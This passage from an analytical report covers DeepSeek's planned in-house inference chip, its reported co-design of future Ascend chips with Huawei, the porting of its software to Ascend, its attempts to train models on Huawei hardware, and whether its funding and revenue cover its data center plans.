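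Huawei takes much of that output. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million Ascend chips. If both estimates count chips in the same way, that would leave about 1.1 million for all other Chinese designers. DeepSeek would have to compete for those with companies that have been ordering chips for years.

DeepSeek would have some advantages as a new foundry customer. 虎嗅网 points out that DeepSeek has cash in the bank and runs its services on its own clusters, so it could use every finished chip immediately. A foundry deciding whether to reserve capacity for several years will find such an order safer than one from a company whose demand might disappear.

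Memory may be harder to get than foundry capacity. If the chip uses high-bandwidth memory (HBM), DeepSeek will have to compete for it with Huawei, Cambricon and Alibaba, and then find a company that can mount it next to the processor. According to the commentary, the chief executive of SK Hynix, a large South Korean memory maker, warned that 2027 could bring the worst memory shortage in history. Supply could remain tight beyond 2030.

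Two investors in DeepSeek's second round have connections to these suppliers. 虎嗅网 names them as 中芯聚源 (China Fortune-Tech Capital), an SMIC-backed fund, and 石溪资本 (Shixi Capital), which planned to invest about 5 billion yuan. The chip designer GigaDevice set up Shixi, and GigaDevice's chairman, Zhu Yiming, also founded the memory maker ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT). These connections could make it easier for DeepSeek to approach either company, but they are not supply agreements.

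### Cost and time

虎嗅网 estimates that developing the chip would cost more than $400 million, or about 2.7 billion yuan. This includes tape-out, which on an advanced process costs from tens of millions to more than 100 million yuan each time and must be repeated if the design has a serious error. Sohail puts the cost in the billions but gives no calculation. Even at several times 虎嗅网's estimate, development would use only a small part of the 150 billion yuan that DeepSeek raised.

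Whether the chip saves money depends on how many DeepSeek makes. A development cost of 2.7 billion yuan would add 270,000 yuan to the cost of each chip if DeepSeek made 10,000, more than the price of a 950DT, but only about 17,000 yuan if it made 160,000. Google, Amazon and Alibaba can spread the cost further because they rent out their chips to cloud customers. DeepSeek has no cloud business, but many companies run its open models on their own servers, and 虎嗅网 suggests that they might buy a chip made for these models. Those customers would probably be in China. Richard Windsor, an analyst at Radio Free Mobile, told Reuters that DeepSeek had almost no chance of selling chips abroad without access to the most advanced manufacturing.

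OpenAI and Broadcom, an American company with long experience designing chips for others, unveiled OpenAI's first inference chip, Jalapeño, in June 2026. According to *Facing US export controls, China's DeepSeek plans to make its own chips* (2026), OpenAI wanted to depend less on Nvidia and to control all the technology behind its products, much as Apple does. DeepSeek also seems to be looking for help from chip-design companies, but it cannot choose freely among foundries with spare capacity, as OpenAI can.

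Alibaba is the closest Chinese precedent, and it took nearly eight years to go from founding its chip unit to shipping chips in volume. It founded the unit, T-Head (平头哥), in 2018 with almost 300 people, including experienced designers from a company it had bought. According to 虎嗅网, T-Head introduced the Hanguang 800 inference chip in 2019, the Yitian 710 server processor in 2021 and another AI chip, the Zhenwu PPU, in 2023. Reuters reports that Alibaba's chip business is now taking market share from Huawei.

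DeepSeek could take less than eight years. T-Head had its first inference chip in about a year, and it spent part of the remaining time on a server processor that DeepSeek doesn't need. But Alibaba had two advantages that DeepSeek lacks. Its cloud business bought most of the early chips, and the Taiwanese foundry TSMC made three generations of them on steadily better processes.

Google is a more hopeful comparison. It took 15 months to get its first AI chip into its data centers, according to 虎嗅网, but it had a complete team and free access to suppliers. The fastest companies that followed needed about three years. 虎嗅网 concludes that DeepSeek will not have a chip in volume before 2028. Three years from mid-2025 would be mid-2028, but only if the early work already counted as serious design. 2029 is more likely if most of the design began after the talks in July 2026.

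The first buildings at Ulanqab should therefore open before the chip is ready, and DeepSeek will have to fill them with other companies' chips. By 2028, Huawei should have a better chip than the 950DT, and DeepSeek's will have to beat that newer chip to be worth making.

### Would it free DeepSeek from Huawei?

Designing its own chip would make DeepSeek less dependent on Huawei, which decides how many 950DTs DeepSeek gets and has already raised their price sharply. DeepSeek could order from the foundry directly, keep the profit that Huawei now earns on each card, and choose which features to prioritize. Jon Peddie Research's *DeepSeek moves toward its own AI chip* argues that AI companies are turning to custom chips mainly for supply and control, since American suppliers still lead in performance.

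DeepSeek and Huawei would depend on the same few factories. Axios' *The AI chip rush is crowding the same narrow pipeline* (2026) argues that AI companies worldwide can design a chip much more easily than they can secure the manufacturing, memory and packaging to produce it in large numbers. Export controls make this harder in China by further narrowing the choice of suppliers. If SMIC gives DeepSeek capacity that Huawei would otherwise have used, China gets no additional chips, and DeepSeek may receive fewer from Huawei.

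DeepSeek would then gain only if its own chip did more inference with the same amount of silicon and memory. 虎嗅网 cites an industry estimate that a chip made for one company's models can cut the cost of inference by 40 to 60 percent compared with a general-purpose one. At that rate, the same money would buy 1.7 to 2.5 times as much inference. The gain over Huawei's chips is likely to be smaller, because Huawei already designs them for AI. DeepSeek is also helping to shape the next ones, The Information's *How DeepSeek Is Shaping Huawei’s AI Chips* reported in October.

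The project may be useful even before it produces a chip. 虎嗅网's July 15 commentary argues that news of it has already helped DeepSeek negotiate with suppliers and recruit staff. A customer that could leave in two or three years has a better chance of getting good prices now. But the project could also hurt DeepSeek if it made Huawei less willing to reserve scarce chips for a future competitor.

So far, DeepSeek is deepening its ties to Huawei. In early December, it released the software it uses to run V4.1 Flash on Ascend chips in its own services, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Other companies can now use the code, which makes Huawei's chips more attractive to them and could lengthen the queue for the hardware DeepSeek is waiting for.

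## Huawei engineers at DeepSeek and the design of the next Ascend chips

DeepSeek's own chip will probably not be ready in volume before 2028. Until then, the company can try to improve the chips it buys, and in October 2026 several outlets reported that it was helping Huawei design future Ascend chips. The design work matters most for training. Huawei's chips already run DeepSeek's finished models, but there is no public evidence that DeepSeek has pretrained a model on them, and it will need Nvidia's chips until it can.

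### What each outlet reported

The Information reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that DeepSeek was working closely with Huawei to shape the design of future AI chips. It added that the collaboration could help China build the most advanced models without Nvidia's technology. Hess (2026), in *DeepSeek-Huawei chip co-design could shift AI training away from Nvidia*, relayed the report on October 20 and described the relationship as closer than is usual between a supplier and a customer.

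Two days later, 虎嗅网 reported more specifically that Huawei engineers had long been working in DeepSeek's offices and were building into the next chip's design the needs DeepSeek had discovered during training. It said DeepSeek could start pretraining on the 950DT as early as the end of 2026, and that Huawei intended to reserve most of the first 960DTs, the 950DT's successor, for DeepSeek.

虎嗅网 did not name a source for any of this, and none of the twelve references at the end of its article has a title about Huawei. The keywords for The Information's article include the 950DT, the 960DT and TileLang, so 虎嗅网 may have taken the details from there. If so, both accounts rely on the same two people, and 虎嗅网's does not confirm The Information's.

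The main addition in November was a reported plan to train DeepSeek's V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips. The Chinese newspaper STAR Market Daily reported the plan on November 3, citing several industry sources, and TechNode relayed it in *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026).

Neither DeepSeek nor Huawei appears to have responded publicly to the reports of joint design. Before those reports, the companies had publicly shown cooperation on software. *DeepSeek Snubs Nvidia for Huawei*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how DeepSeek let Chinese but not American chipmakers test V4 before its release. Chipmakers use such early access to tune their software. *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China’s AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model*, by Chow and Chen, reports that Huawei announced within hours of V4's release that its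 950PR and 950DT chips supported the model.

Joint design would also fit Huawei's stated strategy, which requires a demanding model developer to work with. In September, 华尔街见闻 reported that Guo Ping, the chairman of Huawei's supervisory board, had admitted to new employees that Huawei started early on large language models but did not become a leader. In computing, he said, the goal was to "become Nvidia" by making other companies' models run well on Huawei's hardware.

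### What a model developer can tell a chip designer

A chip designer must decide, years before the chip goes on sale, how to divide a limited area of silicon among calculation, memory access and connections. A developer like DeepSeek can measure how long each kernel waits for data, how large the messages between chips are and how much precision a model can lose before its answers get worse. Its plans for its next models are probably the most valuable information for Huawei, because a new chip has to run models that do not exist yet and developers normally keep such plans secret.

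DeepSeek published many of its wishes for future hardware in May 2025 in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), an ISCA paper on the training of V3 that Liang co-wrote.

Some of the requests are about 8-bit numbers, which take up half the memory of the usual 16-bit ones. To multiply two matrices, a chip multiplies many pairs of numbers and adds up the products. The H800's matrix circuits add 32 products at a time and keep only 13 binary places, counted from the largest product. A product less than about one eight-thousandth the size of the largest is left out of the sum. One such loss is harmless, but a training run repeats the operation so many times that the errors can make it unstable. Zhao and colleagues ask for more exact addition, or for a setting that lets programmers choose between speed and accuracy.

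They also want the matrix circuits to apply scale factors. V3 uses a separate factor for each group of 128 intermediate values and each block of 128 by 128 parameters, so that one unusually large number does not reduce the precision of all the others. The H800 has to move partial results from the matrix circuits to its general-purpose cores to apply these factors, which takes time and loses part of the gain from 8-bit training. In DeepSeek's tests on smaller models, 8-bit training reduced accuracy by less than 0.25 percent compared with 16-bit training.

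DeepSeek also had to work around the slow network between servers. Inside an H800 server, eight chips exchange data at about 160 gigabytes per second in practice, but between servers each chip gets only about 40. V3 has 256 experts in each expert layer and chooses eight of them for every token. If all eight were on different servers, the chip would have to send the token over the slow network eight times. DeepSeek therefore limited each token's experts to at most four servers. The token crosses the slow network once per server, and the faster connections inside the server carry it to the experts there.

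This rule restricts which experts the model can choose, and it exists only because of Nvidia's network. Zhao and colleagues ask for a single network that covers both nearby and distant chips, and for separate hardware to handle the messages.

They estimated how fast V3 could answer if only the network limited it. They assumed each chip processes 32 tokens at a time. For every token, the system sends about 7,000 numbers to nine experts and collects the results, so each layer transfers about 6 megabytes. At 50 gigabytes per second, this takes 121 microseconds. DeepSeek works on two batches at once, so that one calculates while the other communicates, and a layer takes 242 microseconds for both. V3 has 61 layers, so each new token takes 14.8 milliseconds, and a user receives at most 67 tokens per second. With the 900 gigabytes per second of Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 system, the limit would be about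 1,200 tokens per second. Real systems are slower, but the difference explains why DeepSeek cares so much about the connections between chips.

Memory is another bottleneck. Zhao and colleagues estimate that the memory needs of language models grow by more than 1,000 percent a year, while the capacity of high-speed memory typically grows by less than 50 percent. DeepSeek has addressed much of this gap by changing its models to use less memory. V3's KV cache takes about 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 kilobytes for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and in V4.1 Flash the part that grows with the text takes 890 bytes per token. The researchers want hardware makers to stack memory directly on top of the processor and provide a faster link to the server's ordinary memory. Fetching stored caches over the existing link can delay messages to the experts.

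The last group of requests is about reliability. A chip sometimes produces a wrong number without reporting an error, and in a long training run the mistake can spread unnoticed and damage the model. Zhao and colleagues ask for built-in checks and for diagnostic tools that customers can run themselves.

### How well the 950 and 960 fit

Huawei's 2025 roadmap scheduled the Ascend 960 for the fourth quarter of 2027 (Fortune, 2025). At the company's conference in Shanghai on September 17, 2026, rotating chairman Wang Tao moved the 960DT up to the first quarter of 2027. He said performance would double, according to 华尔街见闻. The 960PR, the version for processing prompts, is due in the third quarter.

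ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026) explains that DT stands for decode and training and gives the chip's memory figures. The 970's specifications come from Tom's Hardware, and the 950DT's launch date comes from TrendForce's *Huawei Brings Forward Ascend 950DT Deployment to August* (2026).

| | 950DT | 960DT | 970 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed with 8-bit numbers (petaflops) | 1 | about 2 | 4 |
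| Speed with 4-bit numbers (petaflops) | 2 | about 4 | 8 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 144 | 288 | 288 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 4 | 9.6 | 14.4 |
| Launch, by Huawei's latest plan | August 2026, on Huawei's own cloud | first quarter of 2027 | 2028 |

Epoch AI estimates that the Ascend 950 has roughly half the performance of an H100, so the 960DT should about match the H100 in 8-bit calculation, some four years after Nvidia began shipping the H100. The 960DT's memory would be faster than the B300's (9.6 terabytes per second versus 8), but the B300 would still be more than three times as fast in 4-bit calculation.

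The 960 chip may have less memory than the table shows. 杨 (2026), in *2026华为全联接大会*, reports that a full 960 system will have 4,096 chips and up to one petabyte of high-bandwidth memory. That works out to about 244 gigabytes per chip. Huawei may have rounded the total down, or it may plan a version with less memory, as it did with the 950DT.

How do these designs compare with what DeepSeek asked for?

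| Request from 2025 | What Huawei has announced | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix circuits that apply scale factors | 950DT supports MXFP4, a 4-bit format with shared scale factors | Largely |
| More exact addition of 8-bit products | No public details | Unknown |
| One network for near and distant chips | UnifiedBus, for up to 8,192 Ascend 950s or 4,096 Ascend 960s | Yes, within one system |
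| Separate hardware for messages | A family of UnifiedBus chips for computing, connections, storage and management | Unclear |
| Optical parts close to the processor | Near-packaged optics in the 960 system | Largely |
| Larger, faster memory | Doubled capacity and 2.4 times the bandwidth in the 960DT | Yes, but not stacked on the processor |
| Detection of silent errors | Quick rerouting when a connection fails, but no announced check for wrong results | No evidence |

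WinBuzzer's *Huawei to Debut New Ascend 950DT AI Chip in August* (2026) lists MXFP4 among the chip's supported number formats. MXFP4's scale factors are powers of two, as in DeepSeek's UE8M0 format, so it suits DeepSeek's models. The harder request, for exact addition during training, is still unresolved.

The network is the part of Huawei's design that best fits DeepSeek's needs. If Huawei's chips can send 1 terabyte per second in each direction, the researchers' formula gives a limit of about 1,350 tokens per second for V3. That figure, like the 1,200 for Nvidia, leaves out message delays. Adding Huawei's announced delay of 2.1 microseconds for sending the tokens out and another 2.1 for returning the results lowers the limit to about 800. Within one of Huawei's large systems, DeepSeek might no longer need to restrict a token to four servers, although heavy traffic on shared links could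 bring back some of the problem.

In the 960 system, Huawei also moves the optical parts next to the processors. 华尔街见闻 reports that 5,500 of the new units replace 48,000 conventional modules. The figures are consistent, since both sets can carry a little under 40,000 terabits per second. Huawei says the change saves 550 kilowatts, about 134 watts for each of the 4,096 chips, and doubles the time the system runs without a fault. It expects the system to be available 99.8 percent of the time, with about 17 hours of downtime a year.

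None of this shows that DeepSeek influenced the designs. Zhao and colleagues cite Nvidia's Blackwell chips as an example of built-in scale factors and describe Unified Bus as a new approach to joining networks, so both ideas were already public. Huawei presented the 950 only four months after the paper appeared, which is too little time to redesign a chip. All large model developers also want faster memory and better connections.

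The timing also limits what the engineers at DeepSeek could have contributed to the 960. According to 杨, Huawei announced in September 2026 that it had finished development preparations for the series. Requests made that autumn would have come too late to change the 960's circuits, though Huawei could still change the software and parts of the surrounding system. Earlier requests may have arrived in time, because Huawei had engineers at DeepSeek in 2025. The 970, due in 2028, is the first chip whose hardware the work reported in October could greatly affect.

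### The software that makes Ascend usable

Better hardware will not help DeepSeek much if it has to rewrite its software each time it changes chips. The top layer of that software is a framework such as DeepInfer, which groups users' requests, keeps track of their caches and distributes the work. The framework calls kernels to do the calculations, and the kernels rely on the chipmaker's software (CUDA for Nvidia and CANN for Huawei). When DeepSeek moves to a new chip, most of the work is in the kernels.

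On September 30, DeepSeek released Ascend support for six software components it uses. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) lists them as TileLang, DeepGEMM, DeepEP, FlashMLA, TileKernels and DeepSelect. In TileLang, a programmer describes how to divide a calculation into blocks, and the compiler does much of the translation for a particular chip. DeepGEMM multiplies matrices, DeepEP sends tokens to their experts and collects the results, and FlashMLA handles DeepSeek's compressed form of the KV cache.

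TileLang lets programmers reuse much of a kernel on a second chip, so each new kernel adds less to the work of leaving Nvidia. DeepGEMM and DeepEP, the two libraries closest to the hardware, are harder to share between chips. DeepSeek keeps their Ascend versions in separate repositories, probably because fast matrix multiplication depends on a chip's circuits and fast communication depends on its network.

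Tests by Shan and Patel illustrate the tuning this requires. They ran a memory test on a 950PR with 28 cores for matrix calculations and 56 smaller "vector" cores for other work. The delay was 182 nanoseconds when they split the job into 56 blocks, but more than doubled to 391 with 64 blocks, probably because the chip can process only 56 at once and the last eight have to wait for a second round. A programmer who doesn't know about this limit could lose half the chip's speed.

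Huawei makes this harder by selling chips with different numbers of working cores. A version with 36 matrix cores would have 72 vector cores, so a kernel that fits the smaller version exactly would leave 16 of them idle. Nvidia also switches off faulty cores, but according to Shan and Patel, Huawei grades both the processor and the memory and combines the weaker ones. Ascend software therefore has to run on more varied hardware.

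DeepInfer followed on October 20. Together with the six components, it gives a company most of what it needs to serve DeepSeek's models on either Nvidia or Huawei chips. This lets DeepSeek send requests to whichever chips are available and buy whichever are cheaper. Huawei gets software that its customers would otherwise have to write or wait for.

Shan and Patel think Huawei's software is already mature and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2028 or even 2027. Their evidence is strongest for inference, the main purpose of the software released so far. For training, DeepSeek also needs kernels for the backward pass and a reliable way to coordinate and restart long runs.

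### Why training is the harder test

When a chip fails during pretraining, the whole run usually stops and resumes from the last saved copy. If each chip failed once in five years, a run on 16,000 chips would have a failure about every 2.7 hours. With the 200,000 Ascend 950s that Liang said he would need for a model as large as the world's biggest, there would be a failure every 13 minutes on average. New chips tend to fail more often than established ones, and engineers still have to learn whether a fault comes from the chip, the network or the software.

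Training also needs far more memory per parameter than answering users does. A common method uses about 16 bytes per parameter to store its value, its latest correction and a running record of earlier corrections. For V4-Pro, DeepSeek's largest model, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, the total is 26 terabytes. When the model answers users with its parameters stored in 4 bits each, the model itself takes only 0.8 terabytes. Developers can reduce the 26 terabytes, but they still have to spread the data over many chips and keep the copies consistent.

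### From the failed run to V5

According to reports in August 2025, DeepSeek failed to complete a single successful training run for its planned R2 model on Ascend chips, even with Huawei engineers on site. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* lists unstable performance, slow connections between chips and gaps in CANN as the reported reasons. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia for training and kept Ascend for inference.

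Ten months later, a team that included Huawei had more success with a smaller task. Feng reported on June 5, 2026, that the team had completed post-training of V4-Pro on at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips. Huawei's partners were three research institutions in Shenzhen, including a branch campus of Harbin Institute of Technology. The Shenzhen government announced the work in a social media post. DeepSeek was not among the named participants and, according to Tom's Hardware, had not commented.

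The team updated all of V4-Pro's parameters, which is much harder than adjusting only a small set of added parameters, as many developers do. The result shows that a large group of Ascend chips can run the backward step on a model of this size. But the Shenzhen government gave no test scores, duration or comparison with Nvidia chips, so there is no way to tell how efficient the run was or whether it improved the model.

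The Shenzhen team's work was also far from pretraining. DeepSeek pretrained V4-Pro on more than 32 trillion tokens. Zhao and colleagues report that training V3 on 2,048 H800s processed 273 billion tokens a day, a rate at which 32 trillion would take 117 days. Tom's Hardware puts the 910C's inference performance at about 60 percent of an H100's. If the same ratio held in training, and if V4-Pro needed no more computing per token than V3, 1,000 of these chips would take about 400 days. DeepSeek needs a much larger cluster, where it will face the scaling problems that the Shenzhen team could largely avoid.

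DeepSeek's next attempt is reportedly V5. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, reports that the company plans to use the Ascend 950 as its core training hardware. The word "core" does not rule out Nvidia chips for experiments or post-training. No known report gives V5's size or the number of chips its training would use.

The roughly 16,000 Huawei cards that DeepSeek is reportedly getting could be enough for a start. If they are 950DTs, they would equal about 8,000 H100s on paper, nearly four times the cluster that trained V3. At V3's efficiency and compute per token, they could process 32 trillion tokens in a month. By Liang's estimate, they would be far too few for a model of the largest size. Any chips used to train V5 would also be unavailable to serve users, whose demand DeepSeek already struggles to meet.

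The largest 950 system that Huawei had shown by September was also far too small for such a run. 华尔街见闻 reports that the machine displayed in July had 1,024 chips, an eighth of the full design. Wang said in September that customers had begun to deploy 950 systems on a commercial scale and that more than 1,000 Ascend systems were in place, but that total seems to include older generations.

### A change of plan or a difference between sources?

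In early September, the 950DT order appeared to be for inference alone. By November, the same generation of chips was supposed to train DeepSeek's next main model. The reports came in this order:

| Date in 2026 | First published by | Claim about training | Stated source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early September | Bloomberg | 950DTs at Ulanqab are for inference, with no current plans to train on them | people familiar with the matter |
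| September | The Information | Liang expects Huawei's first training chips as early as the fourth quarter | two people |
| October 22 | 虎嗅网, possibly from an earlier report | Pretraining on the 950DT could start at the end of 2026 | none named |
| November 3 | STAR Market Daily | DeepSeek plans to train V5 on Ascend | several industry sources |

The first two rows already differ, so the difference between the September and October reports does not necessarily mean DeepSeek changed its mind. The Information described Liang's general plans for training, while Bloomberg's sources described one set of chips for one site. DeepSeek could use most of those chips for inference and still train V5 on a smaller cluster elsewhere.

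Liang's remarks in May support this reading. According to the leaked transcript, he estimated how many Ascend 950s he would need to train a very large model, so he was considering the chip for training months before Bloomberg's report. The accounts therefore conflict mostly because their sources knew about different parts of the plan.

DeepSeek's plans may have changed after Bloomberg's report. Its engineers finished the Ascend libraries at the end of September, and Huawei's chips may have done better in tests than they expected. If DeepSeek decided only then to go ahead with pretraining, Bloomberg's account of its "current plans" was correct at the time. The dates in the later reports are compatible, since DeepSeek could begin with a trial run in December and train V5 itself in 2027. As of early December, there was no known report that any pretraining on the 950DT had begun.

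### Most of the first 960DTs

The claim that DeepSeek will get most of the first 960DTs has weaker support, because 虎嗅网 is the only known source and does not name its own sources. The claim is still plausible because Huawei needs a customer that can quickly find faults in a new training chip, and DeepSeek already has Huawei engineers in its offices and much of the software in place.

But even a large share of the first output may be a small number of chips. Huawei admitted at its September conference that supply could not keep up with demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). High-bandwidth memory limits production most, and a 960DT with 288 gigabytes needs three times as much of it as the smaller 950DT. Epoch AI expects 320,000 of the 950DTs in 2026, and their memory would be enough for only about 107,000 of the 960DTs. Huawei would also have to take that memory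 from the 950DTs that DeepSeek and others are waiting for.

DeepSeek also could not use the chips at full scale until some time after their launch. Huawei plans to sell the air-cooled version of the 960 system in the third quarter of 2027 and the liquid-cooled version in the fourth. First-quarter deliveries would probably consist of single servers or small test systems. These would help DeepSeek prepare its software, but it could hardly wait for the large systems if it wants to train V5 in 2027. This may be why the reports on V5 mention the 950.

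### What each company stands to gain or lose

A successful V5 would be a strong advertisement for Huawei's chips. Huawei develops the Pangu models, but Shan and Patel point out that it has no leading model developer of its own to prove that its chips can train a leading model. It also has a large market to win. Nvidia shipped about 2.2 million of the 4 million AI cards sold in China in 2025, and Huawei shipped 812,000, according to figures from the research firm IDC cited by 华尔街见闻.

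Huawei risks designing a chip too closely around one customer. A circuit that suits V5 may be useless to V6 or to Alibaba. Huawei's other large customers may also object if DeepSeek gets new chips first. Huawei is also sharing its plans with a company that has begun to develop its own inference chip.

DeepSeek would get chips that run its models more efficiently, direct help when something breaks and perhaps earlier deliveries. Since it cannot freely buy Nvidia's best products, small improvements in Huawei's chips matter more to it than they would to an American developer. In return, it has to let engineers from a company with its own models and cloud service see how DeepSeek trains its models. The extent of their access is unknown, and a good agreement could limit it, but engineers need to know a lot about an unreleased model to adapt a chip to it.

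The larger risk for DeepSeek is losing time. If V5 runs into the same problems as R2, DeepSeek's best engineers could spend months without producing a model while competitors with access to Nvidia chips move ahead. DeepSeek could fall back on the computing capacity Liang described in May, which is equal to about 20,000 H100s and on paper more than twice that of 16,000 950DTs. As long as it keeps enough of that capacity free for training, a failure on Ascend would delay V5 rather than end it.

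## Whether the money covers the plans

DeepSeek raised about 150 billion yuan in its two funding rounds, more than enough for the 160,000 Huawei chips it reportedly wants and the buildings to house them. Filling a gigawatt of computing capacity with Huawei chips would cost about 250 billion yuan ($37 billion) at autumn 2026 prices. The company cannot build that much capacity quickly, so the shortfall of about 100 billion yuan would come later, probably around 2030. So far, DeepSeek earns far too little to cover it.

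### Epoch AI's $38 billion per gigawatt

Epoch AI puts the cost of VNET's Ulanqab campus at $26.5 billion once it reaches 700 megawatts of IT power, or about $38 billion per gigawatt. Its figures for Huawei's Horinger site, $13.3 billion for 351 megawatts, give the same rate. At that rate, DeepSeek's $22 billion would pay for a little under 0.6 gigawatts.

The two sites have the same cost per gigawatt because Epoch AI assumes a fixed rate. According to its *Methodology*, Epoch AI multiplies a site's estimated IT power by $26 billion per gigawatt for servers and networks and $12 billion per gigawatt for land, buildings and utility works. It uses the same rate for every type of chip and every opening date because the price of AI chips per watt has hardly changed. The figures for VNET and Huawei are therefore not evidence of what either company paid, or of Chinese prices in general. In a separate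 cost breakdown, Epoch AI bases its server price on Nvidia's GB200 system, which DeepSeek cannot freely buy.

Epoch AI has published two other rates, which differ mainly in what they measure. Its earlier rate was $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, which leaves out some of the other computing equipment. Epoch AI now adds 14 percent to server power for that equipment, which converts the earlier rate to $38.6 billion ($44 billion divided by 1.14), close to its current estimate. The rate for a site's total power, including cooling, is typically $30 billion per gigawatt. If DeepSeek's planned gigawatt means total power, $22 billion would pay for about 0.73 gigawatts.

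### A gigawatt at Chinese prices

At 1.56 kilowatts per chip, a gigawatt of IT power can run about 640,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips. They would cost 160 billion yuan at the 250,000 yuan per card that Reuters reported in September.

That price doesn't include the servers, cabinets and network. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* gives a price of about $8 million for a complete Huawei system with 384 of the older 910C chips, or $20,800 per chip. A 910C card alone costs about $16,400, so the rest of the system adds roughly a quarter to the price of the card. This markup is the weakest part of the estimate because the two prices come from different months.

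ChinaTalk estimates that data center construction costs $5.5 million to $6.5 million per megawatt in China, compared with $8 million to $12 million in the United States. If cooling and electrical losses add a fifth to power demand, a site with one gigawatt of IT equipment needs 1.2 gigawatts in total.

| Part | Assumption | Cost (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| 640,000 950DT cards | 250,000 yuan each | 160 |
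| Servers, cabinets and network | a quarter of the card price | 40 |
| Buildings, power and cooling | $6 million per megawatt, 1.2 gigawatts | 48 |
| Total | | 248 |

The total is about $37 billion, close to Epoch AI's $38 billion, partly because two differences happen to offset each other. Computing equipment comes to $30 billion, compared with Epoch AI's $26 billion, and construction comes to $7 billion, compared with Epoch AI's $12 billion. ChinaTalk's American prices would give about the same construction cost as Epoch AI's.

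The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Cost of a gigawatt (billion yuan) | Gigawatts that 150 billion yuan would buy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 248 | 0.60 |
| Cards at the lowest price implied for July, 167,000 yuan | 195 | 0.77 |
| Cards at 300,000 yuan | 280 | 0.54 |
| 1.78 kilowatts per chip | 224 | 0.67 |
| Construction at $10 million per megawatt, as in the US | 280 | 0.54 |
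| The gigawatt includes cooling and losses | 207 | 0.72 |

The figure of 1.78 kilowatts per chip comes from a Horinger building that Epoch AI expects to open in 2028, with 135 megawatts for about 76,000 950DTs. If each chip draws more power, a gigawatt supports fewer chips, so it costs less but provides less computing.

The total depends most on the price of the chips. A 10 percent change in that price moves the total by 16 billion yuan, more than three times as much as the same change in construction costs. ChinaTalk's own example, a 400-megawatt site with $4.2 billion of Huawei hardware and $2.4 billion of construction, comes to only $16.5 billion per gigawatt of total power. That is lower than the estimate here mostly because a 950DT with its share of the system now costs more than twice as much as the 910C did in ChinaTalk's calculation.

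Using Nvidia chips would raise the total far more. If a B300 draws 2 kilowatts, as a chip in the GB200 system does, a gigawatt would power 500,000 of them. At Chinese prices, those chips and their servers would cost 1.2 trillion yuan, eight times what DeepSeek raised. They would perform 4-bit calculations about five times as fast as a gigawatt of 950DTs, so the cost per calculation would be similar.

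### What DeepSeek can afford

The 160,000 chips reported for Ulanqab would need about a quarter of a gigawatt of power. The chips, servers and network would cost about 50 billion yuan and the buildings another 12 billion, which would leave DeepSeek with almost 90 billion.

DeepSeek's own inference chip would take a smaller share. 字母榜's *DeepSeek传筹备IPO，中国AI头部公司融资狂飙* (2026) estimates that total spending on the chip could exceed 10 billion yuan once production begins. If DeepSeek set aside 10 billion yuan for the chip, the remaining 78 billion would pay for another 0.3 gigawatts at Ulanqab. That would leave nothing for Nvidia chips, research staff or the cash reserve that Liang reportedly wants.

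Chips also lose their economic value long before buildings do. If DeepSeek replaced the 200 billion yuan of computing equipment in a full gigawatt of capacity every three years, the longest life Liang gave for Huawei's chips, it would spend about 67 billion yuan a year. New investment can pay for the first set of chips, but DeepSeek will eventually have to pay for replacements from its income.

### Revenue and losses

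DeepSeek's revenue is growing quickly from a very low base. The Information's *DeepSeek’s Revenue Reaches $70 Million as of July, Tenfold Jump from 2025* (2026) cited two people with knowledge of the company's finances. 张 (2026), in *报道：DeepSeek前七个月营收4.75亿元、同比增长10倍，API毛利率达82.9%*, gives further figures from the same report and cites Bloomberg as the source for the net loss.

| Million yuan | January to July 2026 | All of 2025 |
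|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 475 | about 48 |
| Net loss | 715 | 935 |
| Spending on AI infrastructure | about 11,000 | about 1,200 |

The infrastructure spending includes rented servers and purchased chips. 凤凰网科技's *消息称DeepSeek前7个月营收约4.75亿元，算力花了110亿元* (2026) warns against subtracting this spending from revenue to calculate the loss. Rent counts as an expense immediately, but a company spreads a chip's cost over the years it expects to use it. If DeepSeek had spent all 11 billion yuan on chips with a five-year life, they would add 2.2 billion yuan a year to its expenses. Most of its chips arrived only in the spring, so the loss for January to July probably includes little of their cost, and later losses could be much larger.

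DeepSeek kept 82.9 percent of the revenue from its API, through which other companies' software uses its models, after paying the direct costs of providing the service. This share, called the gross margin, was only 44.6 percent for the whole company, probably because the free chatbot costs money to run and brings in little. 张 compares the API margin with OpenAI's 39 percent and the 63 percent that Anthropic expects for 2026, but the company-wide margin is the fairer comparison, and it puts DeepSeek slightly ahead of OpenAI and well behind Anthropic.

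In August, DeepSeek raised V4-Pro's price per million output tokens from $0.87 to $3.96 at busy times and $1.98 at other times, still far below the $25 that Anthropic charged for Claude Opus 5. DeepSeek's annualized revenue reached $1 billion in September, according to 虎嗅网. The Information's *DeepSeek’s Annualized Revenue Hits $1 Billion as Startup Finalizes $7.5 Billion Fundraising* attributes the growth to the price rise and the continued popularity of the models.

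Companies usually calculate annualized revenue by multiplying the latest month's revenue by twelve, so $1 billion means about $83 million in one month, which is more than DeepSeek earned from January to July. The annualized figure assumes that customers keep spending at the same rate for a whole year. If they did so until December, DeepSeek's 2026 revenue would be a little under $500 million. Even a full year at the September rate would leave only about 3 billion yuan after direct costs, assuming the earlier company-wide margin, and DeepSeek would still have to pay for salaries and research.

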